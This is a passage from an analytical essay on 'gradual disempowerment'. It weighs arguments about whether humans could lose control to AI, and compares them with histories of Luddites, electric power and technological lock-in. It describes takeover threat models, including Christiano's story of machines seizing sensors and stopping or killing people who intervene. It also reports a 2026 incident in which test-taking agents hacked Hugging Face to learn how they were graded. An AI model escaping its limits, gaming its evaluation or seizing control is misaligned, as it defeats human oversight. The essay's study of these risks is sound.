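Davidson largely accepts that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need, but he doesn't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power too. If alignment works, they can have honest advisers, will want them, and will learn from them that they are about to lose power. They are also few enough to make a deal, though the claim that rivals can cooperate needs its own evidence. Even in the worst case, he imagines, they could wait in a bunker during a ferocious economic contest and later collect what their AI delegates had won.

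Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people control a state or a large corporation. He argues that the person nominally in charge is often closer to the institution's servant, receiving money and status for doing what it requires. He expects a government's AI to be aligned to the government, whose interests may differ from those of any particular minister. In that case, the humans would rubber-stamp the AI's decisions. An AI aligned to the president personally would instead turn a republic into a dictatorship, which he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight.

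In a hypothetical case, a minister wants to bring caseworkers back to the benefits offices. The ministry's AI tells her, truthfully, that this would break the spending limit, delay payments and expose the department to legal claims. It has not deceived or disobeyed her. She drops the idea, and her successor later does the same.

Davidson would ask who set the system up to care more about the spending limit than about the minister. If ministers saw themselves losing power, they could change its goals. And if it really served the state, it ought to pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. Duvenaud has described one way this could go wrong. A government starts using a slightly superhuman system internally. Some officials want its written principles to put world peace first, others want domestic interests first, and the principles end up as a confused mix of both.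 Factions keep editing them until the system mostly pursues growth for one part of the power structure and everyone else permanently has little influence. Nobody chose this outcome, although people made the edits that led to it.

Honest advice also only helps if someone listens to it. Duvenaud notes that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers today. He calls this pattern "conservation of wisdom", a phrase he credits to fellow AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argues that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. If a leader prefers not to question a cherished belief, a faithful assistant may leave it alone.

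Krueger thinks leaders might even accept the loss knowingly. Someone could choose to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years, then let her AI take over her domain and do as it pleases. If enough people made this choice, those who refused might not keep up. Davidson replied that such an AI would be misaligned, since an aligned one would go on representing its owner's interests. Krueger denied that his story needed misalignment, but said his main objection was that he expects safety to reduce performance a lot, so people who know how to align an AI will still use a less aligned one to compete. This comes close to accepting the dilemma, because misaligned AI is again part of the cause and competition explains why nobody fixes it. Davidson agreed that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned AI, and thought this described the danger better than three institutions making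 one another worse.

### What happened to the kings

Duvenaud and Kulveit both compare future leaders to European monarchs. In Duvenaud's version, the English king once owned everything and had absolute power. Then the important discussions and decisions gradually moved to Parliament and the free press, until the monarch was a figurehead. Kulveit prefers the example of taxes. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that have collected customs duties since about the thirteenth century. The king used to have a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money. Now he has practically no say, although officials still collect the money in his name. If formal power can become ceremonial, owning the machine economy on paper might give people little real power too.

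One reader of the exchange objected that this history leaves out the bloodshed. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded. His son got the throne back on stricter terms. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted more limits. The American colonists left by force after a dispute over taxes, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. On this account, Parliament peacefully asked British kings for the rest of their powers only after this violence, and the kings wisely agreed. The equivalent for AI would be machines seizing some countries violently and the others surrendering, which is a much more traditional picture of AI takeover.

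A second reader doubted the starting point. Medieval kings claimed complete power but ruled only as long as the great landowners allowed it. The landowners tolerated a king because he settled their disputes. When later kings gained the power they had long claimed, that reason for having a king disappeared.

The objection about bloodshed is convincing for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Power may have shifted more quietly after that, because nobody had to threaten a monarch each time the cabinet took over another decision, though every monarch knew that Charles I had been executed. The harder problem for the analogy is that the kings lost their power to people who wanted it. For presidents and chief executives to lose theirs in the same way, something would have to take Parliament's role, and obedient AI would not want to. Kulveit would presumably say that the institution fills that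 role.

The first reader also suggested a version of the story that better supports Kulveit's view. The French court read Voltaire, and some kings and aristocrats became sincerely convinced that they should have less power. People who consume mostly AI-made culture might come to believe the same about themselves. But the court tolerated Voltaire's opinions because hardly anyone who flattered aristocrats was as funny, and AI would make wit plentiful. If groups that favoured human control paid for only 1 per cent of the content, that share might still be about as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the side they liked.

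### How likely each outcome is

Davidson thinks it is coherent to imagine everyone losing power even if alignment is solved. He guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He has no model or data behind the guess, which mainly reflects which problems he would work on first. When 80,000 Hours asked Duvenaud to divide his own estimate between sudden and gradual disempowerment, he instead gave a single figure, a 70 to 80 per cent chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100. This doesn't conflict with Davidson's guess, because Duvenaud wasn't comparing the likelihood of different risks.

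Davidson had more trouble dismissing an intermediate case, in which AI doesn't seek power but also doesn't look after people's long-term interests or tell them unwelcome truths. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies whose customers prefer flattery. To keep up, people have to use systems that put more than 99 per cent of their effort into their own ends. Those who warn about this deploy less AI and become a shrinking minority, while everyone else adopts beliefs that justify continuing. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than a power grab.

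Davidson's other possibility, power concentration, would also be bad, and it could happen in at least two ways. One is a coup. At present, Duvenaud says, someone who announces on the radio that he is the new president has to convince a lot of soldiers, and anybody who knows a soldier can call and ask what is going on. With a robot army, whoever has administrator access doesn't need to convince anyone. The other is the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that the people at the top keep control. Davidson considers this a real risk, distinct from a coup. He therefore accepts that most people could lose control through ordinary decisions, and rejects only the stronger claim that everyone would.

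### Handing over on purpose

Davidson also complains that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. If well-aligned AI ran things better, people would get more of what they want, and refusing could be a grave mistake. He compares keeping humans in charge of such decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them.

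Duvenaud partly agrees with this view. He told 80,000 Hours that a good long-term future probably does involve handing most decisions over to AI, provided that people would, on reflection, approve of how the AI had been running things if it asked them. He wants human values to govern those decisions but doesn't insist that humans make them.

Getting what one wants is different from having control, but people who hand decisions to aligned AI keep control as long as they can take those decisions back. Approval alone is a weaker safeguard because, as Duvenaud's own argument about culture shows, people might approve because the AI had spent forty years shaping what they liked. How much their approval protects them therefore depends heavily on what "on reflection" means.

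Kulveit argues that leaving hard problems to a future aligned AI assumes the AI will be loyal to you personally, as if you had built it yourself. But companies and governments will build these systems, and by then weaker AI will already have changed how much those organisations need people.

Davidson suggests that work on a gradual loss of control can wait, whereas people must prepare now for a sudden takeover because it may leave no chance to respond. He thinks people could observe a gradual loss as it happened and study it directly, with help from powerful AI. Duvenaud worries that people might learn to coordinate only once they have too little influence for it to matter. They currently have a lot of influence but coordinate badly, and he expects coordination to become easier as their influence shrinks. Davidson's advice is sound only if the people who notice the problem can still act on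 it.

### What would stop people taking control back

The researcher Carl Shulman had raised the same difficulty in March 2019, in a comment on Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. A Vox journalist had taken the essay to describe people becoming irrelevant without any robot army, and Shulman thought its wording invited this mistake. He argued that if machines keep running the world against human objections, people will at some point try to take back control, and something has to stop them. By then, he thought, any effective army will consist of robots, so the AI systems must end up controlling or creating military force that people couldn't overcome even if they were united.

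Christiano partly conceded, agreeing about the half of the essay in which AI systems seek influence. In the half about measurable targets, he didn't expect robot armies to be an early problem, because developers would probably manage to build machines that avoid killing people. The problems by that stage would be too complicated for people to see. But he expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps within about a year. He had left the takeover out of the essay because he thought the chance to prevent disaster came earlier, when things got out of control, and that readers who pictured an army would think the failure came later than it did.

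Shulman replied that the intermediate stages are unstable. If people have fairly aligned AI, they will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo the damage. If they have already lost the power to undo it, they will lose nearly everything. Davidson later made much the same argument against his own in-between case, saying that people would have years to put millions of AI researchers to work on alignment. Shulman did allow that the outcome could differ by country, with AI taking over the United States and China, for instance, while Japan keeps control of its own systems.

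Christiano's next attempt at such a story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), supports Shulman's view. In the story, society handles AI more competently than Christiano expects it to in reality. People no longer understand the automated factories, so they judge them by results and fix each failure as it comes up. In one war game, the enemy corrupted a city's communications so that everything there looked fine, and the drones let the enemy take the city. People respond with more cameras, more audits and auditors for the auditors. For a while they can still shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. In the end the machines take over the sensors, and people who try to intervene are "stopped or killed". Christiano has said that every machine in the story is misaligned. The story isn't evidence, but in it even a long and orderly process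 of delegation ends in active loss of control.

If the machines really were obedient, a passive loss would need some other reason to last. *Position*, the later version of the gradual disempowerment paper, says that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". The obvious reason is disruption, since the benefits office can't stop its software without stopping payments. But people could order an obedient system to train new caseworkers and hand the claims over a few at a time, and more capable AI should make this easier. The dependence might last for decades without being permanent.

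Other people could forbid the change and use obedient machines to enforce the ban. The ban might well be permanent, but this would be power concentration. Or nobody might seriously try to make the change, because people had come to like the arrangement or because each country was afraid to go first. A passive loss could then continue indefinitely without any machine resisting, though nobody would know whether it was irreversible until someone tried to reverse it.

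Kulveit describes a case that fits Davidson's dilemma less well. Someone asks a helpful, honest AI whether people are losing power. It says they are, and that only a massive reform of government would stop it. It then politely declines to advise on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and get them both into trouble, and offers mental health advice instead. The AI is following a rule that most people would find reasonable, and no dictator is giving it orders. Davidson could answer that somebody wrote the rule and can rewrite it. That is true if one company wrote it as policy, but less obvious if a legislature, a regulator and several vendors would all have to agree to the change and each was asking the same AI for advice.

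## The view that societies will notice and resist

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, doubts that people would let institutions drift away from them without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues alongside Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating damage, and he thinks both underrate how much people would notice, argue and organise while this was happening.

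Jedlička objects partly because, in both accounts, each change makes the next one easier, as when profits from automation pay for lobbying that permits more automation. He finds no negative feedback, which would work against a change, for instance if layoffs brought in a government that taxed automation. He also thinks the scenarios reduce the public to onlookers. As he reads Kulveit and colleagues, they mention revolt only briefly and assume that AI-run security forces would hold it off. In his reading, they also expect much the same rollout everywhere, ending in disempowerment that is "global and permanent", although countries differ greatly in their laws and politics.

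He traces these faults to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He grants that this view helps identify hard limits, such as how much energy machines need. But it leaves out the people who decide whether to use an invention and sometimes decide against it.

The charge about onlookers is only partly fair. Duvenaud expects a population without jobs to produce a great many activists, and Christiano expects repeated pushes for reform, but both doubt that these efforts would work. Hardly anyone denies that people would resist, so Jedlička needs to give some reason to think they would succeed.

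### What could turn the process aside

Some of Jedlička's reasons concern what people believe. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing will withdraw their money, which makes it fail. In the same way, he argues, whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whether the public blames AI for it. This suggests that a backlash could arrive well before AI has replaced many workers. The public could also fail to blame AI for job losses it did cause. At the benefits office, the queue got shorter, and when the caseworkers lost their jobs, most voters would probably have blamed the budget.

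Beliefs affect politics once people organise around them, and Jedlička imagines two camps. "AI-loyalists" would include AI companies' staff and everyone else whose living depends on the industry's growth. Their opponents would be people whose main experience of AI is losing work or independence. Many of these would be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers were. But the loyalists would have more money, and resistance would give them a reason to spend it.

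He expects a similar split in private life. People who feel watched or steered by AI may show what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Others will grow fond of AI. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment in which children bonded within days with warm, touchable robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. Children who grow up with talking versions may become adults who campaign for AI.

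Countries would also diverge, partly because early choices tend to narrow later ones. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections may soften the loss of jobs, while the Communist Party's power in China lets it control how AI spreads. The Chinese example shows that a state can keep control of AI, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about ordinary people, since the party would keep that control for itself.

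Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI advances so fast that society changes beyond recognition. A social singularity is a break in society caused by people expecting that point, and it could happen first. If enough people believed that AI was about to displace them, they might stop its development, which would keep the prediction from coming true.

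Jedlička recognises that most of these mechanisms could work in either direction. He says a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or even settle a society's path permanently. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely. But a violent and uneven decline could have the same outcome, and he doesn't offer a way to estimate how often it would.

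### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also reject technological determinism, but they expect much less upheaval. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, as they have with other powerful tools, without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

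Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Better models speed up only some of this. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first generating station, because the large gains came only when they redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, which would give institutions time to adapt.

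They think adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. In earlier work they listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Hospitals that tried more complex methods have had bad experiences. The software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

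This is good evidence that institutions are cautious about new methods, but weaker evidence that they are cautious about delegating. An agency can hand over a decision about someone's life to a formula from the 1980s, and the fifty examples suggest that many have partly done so. The invented benefits office wouldn't have needed an advanced model either.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods from engineering and computer security, such as regular audits, automatic shut-offs, and giving a system access only to what it needs. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because they think that person usually ends up approving things without checking them, or the arrangement loses out to a cheaper and less safe one. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They think market forces would be the main reason for adopting such controls, because badly controlled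 AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

Those methods would catch software that malfunctions, but the software in the benefits office worked, and its good results were the reason the manager could let her staff go. An audit could still help her if the auditors asked whether anyone could do the work without the software, though most product audits would have no reason to ask this.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, social media, fits this worry better than their general argument does. Caution has mostly helped self-driving car companies, since Waymo, with a strong safety record, outlasted Cruise, which lost its licence. Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to act. One difference is that everybody can see the harm when a car hits someone, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media has done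 to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like cars and others like social media. A gradual loss of human influence would surely be more like social media.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats slow harms such as concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding as serious, and as more important than an AI takeover if AI is normal technology. It describes them as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but this does not answer the narrower claim about control.

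### Has adoption stayed slow?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that access to AI is different from use, and the early numbers supported them. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

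By 2026, the evidence was more mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, accept that programmers have taken up AI exceptionally quickly, though without the mass layoffs many feared. Outside programming, there was less sign of a break with the past. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who disputes their view of AI's dangers but agrees with them about jobs. He pointed out that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference of historians that people were taking up generative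 AI in the most ordinary way imaginable.

The claim has held up fairly well for jobs and daily life, but badly for software. Software matters more than its size suggests because AI developers are programmers. But none of these figures measures human control. A firm could employ as many people as before while fewer of them could do the work without the AI, and the unemployment rate wouldn't change.

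Slow adoption also supports both sides of the argument. It gives people longer to notice a problem, but it also keeps each step small, which is how control gets lost according to the gradual view. Adoption that stalls well short of replacing most workers would seriously weaken that view.

Narayanan and Kapoor have added some conditions to their framework since 2025. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says it holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself, and he and Kapoor concede in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. But heavy delegation might not require such a break. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that chief executives could leave much of their strategy to several narrow systems.

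Events in 2026 also challenged their faith in ordinary safeguards. Hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between treating such incidents as alignment failures and treating them as computer security failures. Restricting what a system can reach is a very ordinary safeguard, and evidently even a leading developer can't be relied on to do it properly. On the other hand, people are good at noticing break-ins, and this one quickly became public and added to calls to slow down AI development.

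Governments may not then do anything useful. Kapoor and Narayanan want them to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. But they admit that the American government has a poor record on this, which they blame on procedures and veto points that have accumulated over decades. That record is a difficulty for their view, which relies on institutions adapting.

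### The Luddites and Captain Swing

Jedlička cites two waves of machine-breaking in England as evidence that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance. Both waves do show that, but they had quite different effects on the machines.

The Luddite movement began in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Jedlička describes the Luddites as textile workers protesting against power looms, but that description applies mainly to Lancashire. The Nottinghamshire knitters had used knitting frames for generations, and objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings and paid low wages. In Yorkshire, the skilled men who finished woollen cloth attacked machines that did their job. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men.

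Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a while, but the Yorkshire finishers got almost nothing. By one contemporary count, the number of gig mills, a machine they hated, rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, and by then most of the finishers were out of work or only partly employed.

The Swing Riots started in Kent in 1830 and spread across much of southern and eastern England. Farm labourers relied on threshing grain by hand for most of their winter income, and farmers had begun to buy machines that did it. The labourers smashed the machines, burned haystacks and demanded better pay, sometimes in letters signed with the made-up name "Captain Swing". The courts tried nearly 2,000 people. Nineteen were hanged, and the government shipped almost 500 to Australia.

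But many farmers didn't replace the machines. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians whom Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years, and they judged Swing far more successful at stopping machines than the Luddites had been. This was partly because the machines had never been worth much to farmers. Labour was cheap in winter, and farmers paid for unemployed labourers' poor relief through local taxes. They could therefore give up the machines easily, whereas a Yorkshire mill owner who gave up his would have lost business to other mills.

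Some of the people in charge of the labourers also sympathised with them. A group of Norfolk magistrates publicly advised farmers to stop using the machines and raise wages, and the Home Secretary had to tell magistrates not to give in. Even so, the labourers only delayed the machines, which eventually did the threshing. Their wages stayed low, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

Resistance worked best where the machine saved its owner little money and local officials were reluctant to defend it. If AI is as profitable as its developers expect, most employers will be more like the mill owner than the farmer, with much to lose by giving it up.

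### Opposition to AI so far

Americans were uneasy about AI before the incidents of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of adults said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In July 2026, Narayanan described a political backlash already under way and warned AI researchers that it would get stronger if they simply accepted that machines would do much of their work.

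People can be concerned about AI without understanding it, though. After a few weeks away from work, Lambert reported that people he met had heard of the Hugging Face incident but didn't know what to make of it. He thinks most people have received no tangible new goods from AI, and that society resists change more than it did in earlier industrial revolutions. If so, AI companies have less public goodwill to draw on than the makers of cars or refrigerators had.

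People who dislike AI also disagree about what is wrong with it. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, objects even to calling AI normal. If Jedlička is right that descriptions help to create what they describe, calling AI normal could weaken resistance to it, because people seldom organise against something they regard as normal.

Hollywood's writers won the clearest victory. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, studios can't credit AI as a writer or make a writer use it, and must tell writers when material they're given came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. During the strike, studios still needed the writers' scripts, and much of their production stopped without new ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of bargaining power,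 so the strike is evidence only of what workers can win while employers depend on them.

Residents in the United States have blocked or delayed plans for data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of projects affected between May 2024 and March 2025, of which $18 billion worth were blocked and the rest delayed. It counted another $98 billion worth blocked or delayed in the next three months.

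These large numbers are evidence that towns can organise against very rich companies. But the residents mostly object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. A company that loses in one county can often build in another, and even if it can't, the benefits office will keep using its software. A campaign would have to change who makes decisions to count as resistance to losing control, and few have tried so far.

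Jedlička mentions that some opponents have gone further, staging hunger strikes outside AI companies and trying to sabotage models by planting bad training data. He accepts that protests aren't yet large enough to halt AI's spread, but thinks they could grow quickly if they merged with other grievances, such as surveillance. Few people foresee revolutions, even among those who end up taking part, so the small size of today's protests isn't strong evidence that they will stay small.

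### Protest that nobody needs to heed

Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can accept all of this and still expect resistance to fail. Automated policing would remove officials like the Norfolk magistrates, who might sympathise with a crowd or at least tire of making arrests. *AI as Normal Technology* does not address this objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. Most countries are still far from fully automated policing, so for now the objection is hypothetical.

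Persuasion could weaken protest sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that tests of AI persuasion have involved only small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. They may well be right, but people can gradually lose control without being persuaded to act against their interests. The claimants accepted the benefits software without being tricked, since it got them their money sooner. Likewise, the users who protested over GPT-4o in 2025 wanted to keep it.

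People who welcome each step in delegating decisions to AI have no reason to resist, which is the harder problem for Jedlička. The best evidence for his view would be a campaign that forced an institution to take decisions back from AI that worked well and saved money. The gradual view would gain support if delegation kept growing where most people say they oppose it, or if protesters kept winning delays and compensation but no say in who decides.

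## Do widely used technologies become hard to change?

People who try to take decisions back from a technology usually find that many others have arranged their work around it. The historian Thomas Hughes called this growing resistance to change "technological momentum". If AI gains momentum quickly, a society could notice that it was losing control too late to regain it. Noticing late matters less if even very large systems stay open to change.

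### How electric power gathered momentum

Hughes developed the idea by studying electric power between 1880 and 1930. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes a power system whose parts include turbines and high-voltage lines, but also the utilities' managers, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion.

Much of the design of electric power systems was undecided at first. Thomas Edison built his system on direct current, and the industry later settled on alternating current. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a summary of Hughes's 1983 book *Networks of Power*, says that engineers could probably have made either work. Commitments then grew as manufacturers built factories for specialised parts, engineers spent years learning one approach, and banks invested in the equipment. Before 1905,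 General Electric used another company to hold its customers' securities and finance their purchases of its equipment, according to the notes to an essay by Hughes in Johnson's *Technology and Society*. This gave General Electric a stake in its customers' survival.

Laws can shape a system just as firmly. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations, while greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. A Londoner might use different kinds of electricity to toast bread, light an office and read at home. British engineers and their equipment were as good as anyone's, but since 1882 Parliament had passed laws that kept electricity supply within local boundaries so that local governments could regulate the systems or buy them.

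The London case counts against technological determinism, because similar machines produced very different systems under different laws. People kept control of the technology, but as a result electricity in London was expensive and people used little of it. Hughes made the point about determinism in a mid-1980s American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, where he described the British as defending institutions they valued.

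As systems grow, they also tend to absorb sources of uncertainty. *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (Shields, 2007) traces this observation to a 1987 essay by Hughes. For instance, a company might buy its suppliers or try to control the unions. That leaves fewer outsiders able to make it change.

Hughes nevertheless insisted that large systems don't become autonomous, however long they grow. They continue in one direction because many people have reasons to keep them going, and those reasons can change. In "Technological Momentum", the essay that Johnson reprints, Hughes argues that society shapes young systems fairly easily, while older systems do more to shape society. He compares older systems to the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage" of bureaucracy, made more rigid by concrete and steel, but adds that their momentum "is not irresistible".

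Hughes's example is the American car industry after 1973. Petrol became expensive, so drivers bought small imported cars, and Detroit lost sales. Environmental groups won laws on pollution and fuel economy that the manufacturers had opposed. The industry changed because pressure reached several parts of the system at once. When the Los Angeles region later tried more ambitious environmental measures, refiners, manufacturers, unions and driving enthusiasts worked together to obstruct them. *The Technological Infrastructure of Science* equates Hughes's momentum with a degree of autonomy, which seems fair if that autonomy is understood to be only partial.

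### Losing control with nobody taking it

The political theorist Langdon Winner was less confident that anyone was in control. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) asks how people could lose control of their technologies when no machine has a will of its own and no group has seized control. One of his answers is drift, in which many separate choices add up to a result that nobody chose. Another is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. For example, a benefits office might start out wanting to make fair decisions but gradually redefine "fair" as whatever its software can score.

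*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes a tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. The machine cut the plants from the ground and shook the fruit loose, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. It saved growers five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s. Two researchers who studied the controversy found no sign that the developers had wanted these outcomes.

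By then, going back would have meant finding pickers, small farms and perhaps softer tomatoes. The case shows that power can be transferred without anyone planning it. But the large growers did well, and Winner says agricultural research had long favoured their interests, so the case doesn't show that everyone can lose power together.

In *Technology and History* (1986), the historian Melvin Kranzberg called the thesis of Winner and the French writer Jacques Ellul an intellectual cliché. The criticism fits Ellul, who declared technique autonomous, better than it fits Winner, who called it naive to think that technology develops purely by its own logic.

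In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He didn't think better forecasting would solve this, and advised people to prefer technologies they could correct later, even if they performed somewhat worse. The benefits office did roughly the opposite when it dismissed its caseworkers.

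### How an early lead becomes permanent

Hughes's systems have defenders, but the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 paper that people can get stuck with a technology even if nobody defends it. In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose once between technologies A and B. R-users prefer A and S-users prefer B, but everyone gets more from a technology that others already use, perhaps because more staff are trained to use it or more products are compatible with it. In the following version, n people already use A and m already use B.

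| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | 10 + n | 8 + m |
| S-user | 8 + n | 10 + m |

The first R-user to arrive picks A, and the first S-user normally picks B. But suppose more R-users happen to arrive early, so that A has four users and B has one. The next S-user would get 8 + 4 = 12 from A and 10 + 1 = 11 from B, so she picks A against her own taste. Her choice increases A's lead, which gives the next S-user even more reason to pick A.

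An S-user prefers A when 8 + n is greater than 10 + m, which means when A leads by more than 2. R-users already prefer A at that point, so once A leads by 3, everyone who arrives chooses it and B's share falls towards zero. The same happens in reverse if B leads by 3. If the two kinds of user are equally likely to arrive, and follow their own taste when the choice is a tie, one technology gains a lead of 3 after only nine arrivals on average. Each technology is equally likely to win, and nobody can predict which will. Without the benefit from other users, the market would split about evenly.

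A seller can also pay to put its technology ahead. Suppose the first three people to arrive are all S-users. A's seller has to pay the first a little over 2 to make up for her preference, the second a little over 1, and the third almost nothing. After spending a little over 3 in total, the seller gets every later customer without paying them. So selling below cost early on can make sense, though companies also do it for more modest reasons.

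The result holds only if the benefit from other users is large compared with differences in taste. If that benefit stopped growing after the second user, no lead would be enough to draw S-users away from B.

Now suppose that 100 people use A, and that someone improves B until it is worth 5 more than A to each of them, leaving aside the benefit from other users. An R-user who stays with A gets 10 from A itself and 99 from the other users, for a total of 109. If she moves to B alone, she gets 15. If all 100 move, she gets 15 + 99 = 114. The S-users' figures are each 2 lower, so they too would gain if everyone moved but lose if they moved alone.

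This kind of lock-in keeps individuals from switching, but not a body that can move them all. That body may only need to move 48 people. An R-user still on A would then get 63 by switching and 61 by staying, so the rest will follow on their own. The body doesn't have to be a government. A seller could sign people up on the condition that nobody switches until 96 have agreed, at which point each of them would get 110 instead of 109.

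British electricity eventually changed in much this way. In 1926 Parliament created the Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid and converted areas on other frequencies to a common standard. A single London utility would have gained little from adopting the standard alone.

Organising a move is usually harder than in the model, where everyone would be glad to move. In Hughes's systems, some people would lose money or their careers, and they can lobby the body meant to organise the move. A ministry could order every benefits office to abandon a vendor's file format, but the vendor would presumably fight the order. If the users are countries, there may be no body to organise the move.

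### The keyboard

"Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. In his account, Christopher Latham Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s, partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned to touch-type on this layout, so offices bought machines that used it, and typing schools taught it because offices had those machines. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched, even though David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

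Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy study for "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) and found it unconvincing. The two groups of typists weren't comparable, and Dvorak himself was the Navy's expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. Liebowitz and Margolis trusted a 1956 test for the US government's General Services Administration more. In that test, ten typists needed about 100 hours of training on the Dvorak layout to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then trained further, the QWERTY typists improved more.

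People still dispute how much better Dvorak's layout is. His supporters accuse the man who ran the 1956 test of bias, and its groups were tiny. Other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the advantage at only a few per cent. If that is right, offices were sensible to stay with QWERTY, and the case shows that a choice can persist without doing much harm. David replies that path dependence, his term for the lasting influence of early events, doesn't require a bad outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis care mainly about cases where people knew of a better option and could have adopted it at an acceptable cost, and they think these are rare.

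Anyone can now switch a computer to Dvorak in its settings, without buying a new machine or persuading an employer, but few people do. Either the gain is small or retraining is too much trouble. The trap with 100 people no longer describes the situation, but old habits can be enough to keep a technology in place after the original obstacle to changing it is gone.

### The reactor

Nuclear power is a better test because much more was at stake. In a 1990 study, the economist Robin Cowan asked why most of the world's power reactors use ordinary ("light") water to cool the core and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the early 1950s, several other designs looked at least as promising for producing electricity, including reactors that used gas and graphite or heavy water.

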